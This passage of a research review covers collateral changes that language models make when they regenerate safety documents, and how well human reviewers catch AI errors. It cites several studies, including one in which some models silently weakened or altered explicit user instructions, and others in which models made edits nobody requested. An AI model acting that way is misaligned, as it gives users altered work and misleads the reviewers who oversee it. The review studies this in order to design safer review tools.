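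Studies of AI agents that write research reports had similar results. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to add or correct one specific item. Each agent did so at least 90% of the time, but the agents often damaged other content. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents broader advice, such as which topics to investigate more deeply. After the first round of advice, the agents met only 35% to 40% of the requirements their reports had previously failed.

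Both studies tested the same open-source agent running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini. It carried out 93% of the specific requests, but after general advice it met 35% of the requirements it had previously missed. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because Sabharwal and colleagues counted every missed requirement, including those the advice did not cover. The general advice still worked better than telling the agent to reflect on its own report, after which it met 15% of the missed requirements.

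### Corrections spread over several messages

A reviewer working through a table may send one correction, read the result and then send another. Models tend to perform worse when information arrives in pieces like this. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into parts and revealed them one message at a time. Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the parts. The models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on that answer after new information contradicted it.

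Newer models still have this problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the loss depended on the model and the task, and a model that did better with full instructions did not necessarily do better when it received them in pieces. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat also did worse over several messages than in a single one.

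Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies were misleading it. They took 237 conversations in which performance had dropped, replaced one reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model continue from there. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer. Replacing all the earlier replies improved results only slightly on average, so the harm was concentrated in a few replies.

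Deleting the whole conversation would be a mistake, though, because Kikuta's models needed it to identify which fields depended on others. A reasonable compromise is to give the model the current table and all the reviewer's messages but leave out the model's earlier explanations. A reviewer with several corrections could also send them together. Neither study tested these arrangements on safety documents.

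The tendency to guess also matters when a correction is ambiguous. If a model guesses whether the trailer has brakes, it still produces a finished row, and the reviewer may not notice the assumption. There is little evidence on how well models ask clarifying questions before editing. Eight of the hard tasks in OfficeEditBench required the product to ask a question first, but the test checked only whether the question covered certain topics and then gave a fixed reply. A tool could make assumptions easier to notice by requiring the model to list them beside each proposed change.

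### Correcting a formal specification

Some safety teams turn plain-language requirements into a formal specification, which a program can check for errors. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) had four language models write system descriptions in SysMLv2, a formal language for recording a system's parts, behaviour and requirements. A program checked each description and returned any error messages to the model, which tried again until no errors remained. The first attempt passed in 51% of 604 cases, and all eventually passed.

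As with FORGE, the loop worked because a program could detect the mistakes. But this program checked only whether engineering software could accept the description, and no person corrected the description's meaning. In one task, a blood glucose meter must detect a flat battery and warn the user, but a description that left out the warning could still pass.

An earlier tool, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), uses language models to translate sentences into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen over time. It shows which part of a sentence produced which part of the formula, and the user can add, delete or edit these partial translations. For example, "After a fault, the module releases the brakes" could mean that the module releases them immediately or at some later time. If the tool chooses the second meaning and the user intended the first, the user can correct that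 part alone. Because the correction is attached to a particular part, the model doesn't have to infer where it applies.

Research on database queries had already dealt with users who could not read the query language. In *Speak to Your Parser* (2020), Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah showed people a plain-English explanation of a wrong query and collected their descriptions of what to change. A safety engineer who doesn't know temporal logic would need a similar explanation, and an error in that explanation could keep the engineer from noticing an error in the formula.

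### Standards that change during the review

A reviewer may not know exactly what they want until they see a draft. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied people who graded model outputs to set up automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise the criteria.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort user feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. In one example of feedback that does not, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The first answer was not wrong, because the user had not mentioned this requirement.

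In a hazard table, a reviewer might approve 40 rows before deciding that C3 is appropriate only when following drivers have less than a second to react. Any C3 among those 40 rows then needs to be rechecked. If the reviewer corrects only row 41, the table will contain two standards. The reviewer can instead state the new rule in plain language, and the tool can list the earlier rows that the rule might affect. The reviewer should approve each change, because the model may misread the rule or the rows may differ in ways the rule doesn't cover.

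Changing standards also make catch rates harder to measure. A reviewer who leaves a planted C3 alone may have missed it or adopted a standard under which it is correct. Researchers can tell these apart only if they ask reviewers to explain their decisions or agree on the criteria beforehand.

### Words or direct editing

None of these studies compared safety reviewers who typed their corrections with reviewers who described them. But the errors that models made suggest which method suits which correction:

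| Correction | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong rating | Type the new value | Typing cannot change the wrong row |
| Exact wording or an agreed limit | Type it | A model may paraphrase it or drop a condition |
| The same misjudgement in many rows | Describe it, then approve a list of changes | Typing is slow, but the model may include too many rows or too few |
| A fact missing from the draft, such as a slope | Describe it | The fact may affect several ratings and descriptions |
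| A missing hazard | Describe it, then review every new field | The model has to write the whole row, and any field in it may be wrong |

A tool can also combine the two methods. The reviewer types C2 and adds a short reason, a program recalculates the integrity levels, and the model proposes changes only to the written text that depends on the rating. The model doesn't have to find the field or interpret the new value, but it still has to find every affected passage, and the models in these tests made most of their mistakes at that step. The tool should therefore show the reviewer which linked passages the model left unchanged, as well as its proposed edits.

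## Tests of what else changes when an artifact is regenerated

Collateral change can happen because a model that regenerates a table rewrites every cell, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, including cells a reviewer has already approved. The reviewer approved only the old text, so the new text is still unchecked.

Even a low error rate matters in a large table. Suppose a hazard table has 40 rows of nine fields, and a model has a 99.9% chance of reproducing each of the 360 fields correctly. If errors are independent, about 30% of regenerations will alter at least one field. Over five regenerations, the chance of at least one alteration rises to 83%. In tests, however, errors have tended to cluster, so fewer regenerations may alter the table than this estimate suggests, but those that do will alter more fields.

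### Twenty edits in a row

Wu and Wu tested one request at a time, but a safety document may go through dozens of corrections. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how damage builds up over many edits. Its test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The researchers wrote pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, a model splits an organisation's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document, so the test needs no reference answer. Each of 19 models carried out ten pairs in a row, or 20 edits. Every edit took place in a new session, where the model saw the current documents and some related files it did not need.

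After each pair, a program extracted the document's content and compared it with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms or reordering the ingredients has no effect.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe loss |
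|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

These three models were the best and lost about 25% on average, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. Severe losses, defined as drops of at least 10 points in one pair of edits, account for about 80% of the total damage. Many runs of the best models therefore had no severe loss, while others lost a lot at once. A reviewer who sees several clean regenerations could easily conclude that the next one needs no checking.

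The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. A program that counts the rows in a hazard table would detect a deleted row but not a changed rating.

DELEGATE-52 gives the parts of a document different weights, so a score of 75 does not mean that a quarter of the words are wrong. The score also combines collateral change with mistakes in the edit itself. For example, if a model converts a ledger into euros and back, bad arithmetic lowers the score even though the instruction covered every amount that changed.

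Most corrections to a safety document are also easier than these tasks. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting or merging it, caused more damage than local ones. Damage also varied by document type. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models made no significant errors over 20 edits, but even the best model reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Microsoft Research's follow-up post of May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and adds that working products can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools.

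The scores after two edits are probably a better guide for a single correction, but they do not predict what happens to a document over many rounds. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but after 20 edits GPT 5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, the documents kept degrading, but more slowly, and GPT 5.4 ended below 60.

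Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Both results support giving a model only the section it has to change, although it could then miss content elsewhere that depends on that section.

When four GPT models were given basic tools to read and write files and run code, their final scores fell by an average of 6 points. A short program can change one cell and leave every other cell alone, but the models often wrote out files themselves instead of using code to edit them. GPT 4.1 made only 10% of its edits by running code, and GPT 5.4 made 45%. The experiment shows that access to these tools is not enough, but it does not show that small, targeted edits fail.

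### Newer models

Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, have since replaced the ones tested, but nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for them. They may well score higher, as the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. But other tests suggest that a more capable model does not always leave more of a document unchanged.

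*GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, by the evaluation company Toloka, compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on 711 business workflows. Every version of GPT-5.6 scored lower than the matching version of GPT-5.5. In two-thirds of the workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, GPT-5.6 took an unnecessary action, such as creating a duplicate record, or wrote a wrong value. The workflows are private, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the test.

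Programming shows a similar pattern. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines 530 working code repairs by five leading models, selected because they changed much more than necessary. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks that the task did not need, and 35% changed something about how the program behaved, such as its output. Because of how the repairs were selected, these percentages do not apply to repairs in general. In a separate test of Qwen coding models, larger models repaired more programs but did not consistently make fewer unnecessary changes. An instruction to preserve the existing code did reduce such changes, so a reviewer could usefully add a similar instruction to a correction.

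Some unrequested changes may come from a model departing from its instructions rather than from poor copying. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear business instructions, such as drafting agreed payment terms. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered what the user had asked for in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 30%, compared with an average of 6% for the other 13 models. These were first drafts, so the test does not measure how often the models would alter approved text. But a model that departs from explicit instructions while drafting might also soften a strict safety requirement while regenerating the section around it. Such a change would be harder to notice than a copying error because the new wording would probably sound reasonable.

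### Expert requests to revise a drug-safety report

The test closest to a real safety review used TSAssistant, the Roche tool that drafts drug-safety reports section by section. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the tool, tested whether an expert's request would improve a section or damage it. They made 12 requests about three proteins, each on a fresh copy of a report, and compared the section before and after. A domain expert labelled every changed sentence as beneficial, neutral or harmful, counting a change as harmful if it introduced an error or removed correct information.

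| Type of request | Requests | Changed sentences | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add missing content | 8 | 274 | 79.9% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Put the most important risks or organs first | 2 | 113 | 66.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Make statements consistent across sections | 1 | 63 | 47.6% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| Improve accuracy | 1 | 20 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| All requests | 12 | 470 | 72.6% | 22.1% | 5.3% |

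Most changes helped, but each request altered an average of 39 sentences, about two of them for the worse. An expert who made ten requests and checked only the part they asked about could leave around 20 harmful changes in the report. Neutral changes also add work, because the expert has to read an average of nine reworded sentences per request to confirm that nothing important has changed.

Most of the harm came from two requests about the same protein. The percentages imply 25 harmful sentences, and combining the results by type of request with those by section shows that 18 came from these two requests. One asked which organs were most vulnerable if a drug blocked the protein. The other asked for the risk assessment to distinguish a complete loss of the protein's function from partial blocking by a drug. The second request produced the 14.3% figure, which represents nine sentences from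 a single revision, so it is a reason to check such revisions closely but not a reliable estimate of how often they cause harm.

Zheng and colleagues considered one reviewer sufficient because the labels rested on facts that the reviewer could check in public databases. This works for a wrong number or an invented study. But they also counted some changes as harmful because the tool had moved down content that the reviewer thought equally important, and another expert might disagree. The tool's developers also designed and ran the evaluation, so an independent test would be more convincing.

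The 5.3% is a share of the changed sentences, and it does not measure how much previously correct content the tool damaged or show whether the harm was inside or outside the material it was asked to change. Each request started from a fresh copy, so the test could not show whether harm builds up over several rounds, as it did in DELEGATE-52.

### Limiting what the model can change

A tool can avoid much of this damage by letting the model write only a small part of the document. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes such a tool for research papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The model sees the text with numbered lines and may replace one block of up to 40 lines. A program makes the replacement, then checks whether the paper still compiles into a readable document and whether its citations and experimental results appear in approved records. If either check fails, the program restores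 the previous version.

Yang planted eight kinds of fault in each of 24 short articles and compared PatchWrite with rewriting a whole section. No model wrote either set of edits, and Yang scripted the whole-section rewrite to change an unrelated sentence every time, from saying that a model had 12 layers to saying it had 16. PatchWrite preserved that sentence in all 192 cases and the whole-section rewrite preserved it in none, but this doesn't show how often a model would make such a change.

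The rewritten sections passed both checks in all 192 cases even though the number of layers was wrong, which shows a weakness in the checks. PatchWrite's own edits left the number intact because they replaced only one line.

The runs with live models are more informative. Yang gave each model a short description of the fault and let it propose its own edit:

| Result | Qwen3.7-plus | Qwen3.7-plus with a clearer prompt | Kimi K2.6 |
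|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that passed the checks | 144 of 192 | 192 of 192 | 168 of 192 |
| Passing edits that fixed the fault by a strict test | 135 | 163 | 153 |
| Passing edits that left the sentence about layers exactly as it was | 136 | 188 | 154 |

Most of the apparent collateral change in the last row is probably harmless. In the first Qwen run, eight edits altered the sentence about layers, and eight failed repairs of a fault involving a mathematical sign changed how the number 12 was written but not its value. In the Kimi run, both counts were 14. The altered sentences and the failed repairs probably come from the same edits, so the live runs contain no clear case of a model changing an unrelated fact. But Yang did not have a live model rewrite whole sections for comparison, so the runs do not measure how many such changes the small edits prevented.

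All 48 of Qwen's rejected edits in the first run were attempts to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the tool does not allow. Adding one sentence to the prompt solved this for Qwen, but Kimi then failed mainly for a different reason. When an edit is rejected, PatchWrite normally has the model rewrite the whole section, so approved content loses its protection in the cases that are difficult for the model. For a safety document, it would be better to stop and ask the reviewer.

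Small edits also make under-editing more likely, since the content that depends on a correction may lie outside the permitted lines.

Locks protect fields more directly, but they can cause under-editing, and a locked field's meaning can still change when the text around it changes. If a reviewer has locked the ratings S3, E4 and C2 for a busy motorway and the model shortens the description to "motorway", the same ratings now cover empty roads as well. A tool should therefore lock the description together with the ratings based on it.

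*RevGuard* (2026) describes a more flexible kind of lock, in which a contract sets out what an edit may change and which version of the document it applies to. A program previews the result and saves exactly what it previewed. In tests with deliberate faults, this method saved none of the faults, while a looser patching method saved more than a hundred in each set of tests. The tests covered small edits to LaTeX documents and did not examine whether the permitted changes were factually correct.

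Strict controls can also block correct work. *Agent Mesh* (2026), a report on a system in which AI agents hand tasks to one another, lists 12 such incidents. In one, a test program left behind an empty file, and the controls treated it as an unauthorised change by an agent. Some incidents wasted a lot of work, and one agent took 107 turns without getting a single change accepted. In a safety team, repeated false alarms could lead engineers to switch the controls off.

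### Comparing the new version with the approved one

Another approach is to let the model write freely and have a program list every difference from the approved version. The list shows a reviewer which rows of a table have changed since they approved it, which they could miss if they only reread the table and judged whether each row was plausible.

Suppose a table of 40 hazards contains two rows on sudden braking. The motorway row has the ratings S3, E4 and C3, which give level D. The town row has S2, E4 and C2, which add up to 8 and give level B. The reviewer writes, "Most drivers behind can brake in time on the motorway, so make controllability C2 there and update whatever depends on it." The model regenerates all 360 fields, and the comparison finds six differences:

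| Row and field | Approved version | New version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, controllability | C3 | C2 | The reviewer asked for it |
| Motorway, explanation | Following drivers cannot react in time | Most following drivers can brake in time | Follows from the correction |
| Motorway, integrity level | D | C | Follows from the correction |
| Town, controllability | C2 | C1 | None |
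| Town, explanation | Some following drivers will not stop in time | Nearly all following drivers can stop in time | None |
| Town, integrity level | B | A | Follows from the unrequested C1 |

A reviewer who only reread the new version would probably miss the change to the town row. The row's explanation supports C1, and the ratings add up to 7, which correctly gives level A, so a program that checks the row against the lookup table would also pass it. The reviewer's evidence concerned motorway drivers, and cars in town often follow more closely, though the new rating might look like a sensible application of the reviewer's point. Once the comparison has shown the change, the reviewer can reject it or look for evidence on town traffic.

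For this to work, the program has to match each row with its earlier version. If it matches rows by position, inserting one hazard near the top will make every later row look different. *ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a slide editor by giving each element a permanent identifier. Its program can then list which elements the model changed, added, removed or moved. A hazard table needs similar identifiers, and the model must not be able to rewrite them.

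The comparison should also check individual fields rather than measure general similarity. Laban and colleagues found that general measures of similarity, including the judgement of GPT 5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in their more detailed scores. Two hazard tables that differ only in one rating are almost identical as text, yet that difference may determine whether engineers build a safeguard. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of edits to Word documents, scores the requested change separately from the rest of the document, and the rest passes only if a program finds no difference in any of the elements it checks.

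Free text is harder to compare than ratings because models often reword it. If the expert in the TSAssistant test had seen only a list of differences, about a fifth of the entries would have been harmless rephrasing. Many such entries could lead the expert to approve the rest without reading them. A tool could list changes to numbers, ratings and conditions first, or tell the model to copy any sentence that doesn't need to change.

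A comparison also cannot show a change that should have happened but did not. In the braking example, a test requirement that still assumes level D would not appear among the six differences. Sentence labels like those in Kruthof's benchmark could help with both problems. They mark each sentence as the direct target of an edit, content that must change as a result, or content that must stay the same. If a tool stored this information for each correction, it could flag changes outside the first two groups and missing changes within them.

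### Undoing edits and reopening approvals

A tool can also undo a regeneration that makes the document worse. In the slide editor, a model scores each edit against the user's instruction, and the editor tries again if the score is too low. The editor retried 18 of 53 tasks. Thirteen improved, two stayed the same and three got worse. Returning to the earlier version whenever the score fell removed all three declines. This result is limited because Jang and colleagues used the same scores to detect the declines and to decide when to go back. The editor would have kept any error the scoring model missed.

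PatchWrite's checks have a similar limit. In one live run, a model replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different sentence, and the edit passed because the citation was on the approved list. A safety tool would make the same mistake if it confirmed that a requirement cites an existing safety goal without checking that it cites the right one. PatchWrite's checks can also reject correct work. In the product that uses PatchWrite, 45 of 157 recorded checks failed because a number in a table was missing from the experimental log. According to Yang, this could mean that the number was invented or that the log was incomplete.

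Undoing a whole regeneration discards the good changes along with the bad. In the braking example, it would remove the mistaken C1 in the town row but also restore the C3 that the reviewer had just corrected. Undoing changes to individual fields avoids this, provided the tool then recalculates any levels that depend on those fields.

The remaining remedy is for people to review part of the document again. Reviewing everything after each correction is safest but often takes too long, so a tool can cancel only the approvals of fields that depend on the corrected one. In the brake study, eight safety goals had 198 requirements, or about 25 per goal. At two minutes per requirement, reviewing the requirements for one goal takes about 50 minutes, while reviewing all 198 takes more than six and a half hours.

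This method relies on complete links, which are hard to record for free text. Used alone, it would also miss most collateral change, because a field can change even when it has no connection with the correction. The town row did not depend on the motorway row, so its old approval would have stayed in place beside the new C1. A tool therefore needs to reopen every field that the comparison shows has changed, and every field that depends on one of those changes.

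## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Reopening a field for review helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people notice errors, using data tables, quiz questions, medical cases and X-rays. Catch rates ranged from about 20% to over 80% and varied with the kind of error and what the reviewer already knew. None of these experiments tested safety engineers or used a hazard table, so the results are a better guide to which errors are hard to catch than to how many a safety team would miss.

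### Checking data from medical studies

The closest match to field-level review comes from systematic reviews, which combine the results of medical studies of the same question. Before combining them, someone has to copy facts about each study, such as the number of patients, into named fields. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction by Anthropic's Claude, checked by a person, with extraction done entirely by people in six ongoing reviews. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an entry helped to judge the results.

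| Measure | Claude's draft, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items handled correctly | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Values found, out of all those that should have been | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Recorded values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The checked drafts were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference in major errors was small enough to be due to chance. They also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently.

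Missed items were the most common error with both methods. Recorded values were wrong only about 1% of the time, but both methods missed more than one value in ten. People who extract data usually work from a form that lists what to look for, so a missing value tends to leave a visible blank. Reviewers of a hazard table may miss more, because a missing row leaves no blank.

These figures don't show what share of errors the checkers caught, because the final error rate of 9.0% could be due to good drafts or good checking. Assuming the checkers introduced no errors, they caught half of the errors if 18% of the items in Claude's drafts were wrong, and none if 9% were. The study is still encouraging for safety teams, because it tested people on their own work and the drafts did not make the results worse. It used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models would probably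 draft better.

The two methods agreed on only 77.2% of the items, even though each was right about 90% of the time. They must often have made different mistakes or recorded different but acceptable values. A team that can run two separate analyses of its most important fields could use the disagreements to decide what to check again.

### Obvious errors and plausible ones

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did measure how often reviewers caught errors. Its 2,784 participants were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, along with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, basing the errors on mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. They scored the workers'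 answers on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

The workers caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure depended on the difference between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

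In a hazard table, an integrity level that does not match its ratings is an obvious error, like a wrong digit, and a program can flag it. A C3 that should be C2 is more like a broken rule, because it looks plausible. This leaves reviewers with the kind of error that the crowd workers mostly missed.

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises this experiment as showing that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes extra effort or when they view AI favourably. The original paper supports both findings, but the extra effort did not reduce overall accuracy. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a regression that accounted for other differences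 showed no effect on accuracy.

The extra effort therefore seems to have made workers less ready to object without making them worse at distinguishing errors from correct content. The formula for field review implies that this reluctance does more harm when errors are common, as they were here, than when a draft has few errors.

The finding about attitudes comes from the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI and automation at least a week earlier. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also objected more often to figures that were correct. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. Beck and colleagues did not assign people their attitudes, so sceptical workers may have differed in other ways, and the result only weakly supports choosing reviewers by their opinion of AI.

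Showing workers three wrong figures at the start, rather than three right ones, did not clearly make them more careful afterwards. A bonus for the most accurate 10% also did not clearly improve accuracy. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on right ones, so a log of only the time spent on each field would have been unlikely to show which errors a reviewer had noticed.

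### When checking makes people more confident

More time should help reviewers find errors, but it can also give them more chances to find support for a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers in subjects they mostly did not know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

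In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

That original answer was wrong on one of each participant's four questions, or 192 cases in all. Participants ended with the right answer in 72 of these cases, a catch rate of 38%. But in 20 of the 72, the model changed its position during the conversation to support the right answer. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working on models that stay consistent when they are wrong. It may also fail on a safety document whose ratings, reasons and integrity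 levels are all consistent with the same mistaken assumption.

The second study gave people much more time and access to other sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers written by GPT-4. For each answer, the freelancers read the model's reasoning and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, which did not help. After about 16 hours of research per person, the two groups were 73% and 74% accurate, no better than if they had accepted every answer.

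The research also made participants more confident in the model's answers, including wrong ones, although their confidence in wrong answers rose less. Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This is a particular danger for structured artifacts because most of the fields in a row may be right. An engineer who confirms the driving situation, the severity and the exposure may feel that the row is correct before reaching the controllability rating, even though none of those checks shows how drivers will react.

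Ten more people did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. If the pattern holds, a draft may help weak reviewers and hold back the best ones, and a company would see no change in its average score.

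### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice lowers physicians' accuracy, even though they know far more about the answers they are checking than the people in the confirmation-bias studies did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

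About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group that received only unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group that received planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first listed diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The errors affected only half of the cases, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average drop.

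The trial attributes this drop to automation bias, but its design cannot separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of having less good advice. Physicians who received planted errors had only three good recommendations, compared with six for the other group, so they would probably have scored lower even if they had spotted and ignored every error. A third group without any AI advice would have shown how much of the difference came from following wrong advice.

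A study of skin disease comes closer to separating the two because its participants answered each question before seeing any advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each one, they saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites medical sources for its answers. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

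Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened when CORA was wrong:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The physicians therefore caught 34% of CORA's errors. They had known the answer in 48 of the 92 cases but abandoned it in 17 of those. They kept 65% of their accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 56% for the lay raters Shi and colleagues tested with Sonnet's answers. Both figures are far above the 10% that Siddique assumes for engineers reviewing an AI's hazard analysis. But the physicians had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, while an engineer who starts from a draft may never form one.

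Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have read the citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, the result is a warning for tools such as TSAssistant that attach a source to their claims, because a source on the right subject can make a wrong claim look checked.

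Radiologists had even more trouble when an AI suggested the wrong category on a rating scale. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays for signs of cancer. The AI's suggested rating was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

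This task resembles reviewing a severity or controllability rating, since the expert must place a case on an ordered scale when there is already a suggested answer. Experience more than doubled the catch rate, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong.

The effect may have little to do with AI. The same paper describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. If that also applies to engineers, having a junior colleague write the first draft instead of a model would not solve the problem.

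People can do much better when they review draft medical notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical records, cites evidence that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so it stands out. *For the record* also states that omissions from AI-drafted notes may be particularly hard to identify.

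That comparison does not measure how well clinicians catch plausible errors planted in a complete draft. In the experiments with planted errors, physicians judged one diagnosis or rating at a time, and none had clinicians correct a full AI-drafted note, patient message or radiology report. A long document adds a difficulty because the reviewer also has to decide where to look closely.

### Correct answers that people reject

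Reviewers can also make a draft worse by rejecting what it got right. The dermatology physicians, answering for themselves, gave the correct answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. If they had been reviewing CORA's answers and had replaced them with their own, the number of errors would have risen from 92 to 128.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, because language models do well on the kind of test the questions came from. But other medical studies have had similar results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

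Pathologists may also have failed to adopt many of a model's correct diagnoses. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the model was wrong in only 120 of them. The pathologists confirmed a correct diagnosis in 4,327 cases and corrected one they had got wrong without help in 477. If these two groups include every correct final diagnosis, the pathologists were wrong in the other 460 cases, and the model was right in at least 340 of those.

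People may sometimes reject good advice because of how accepting it would make them look. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants in the treatment group followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, yet the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. If a safety manager treats the number of changes as proof of a careful review, engineers might likewise alter correct fields to show that they had read them.

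### Why the results differ

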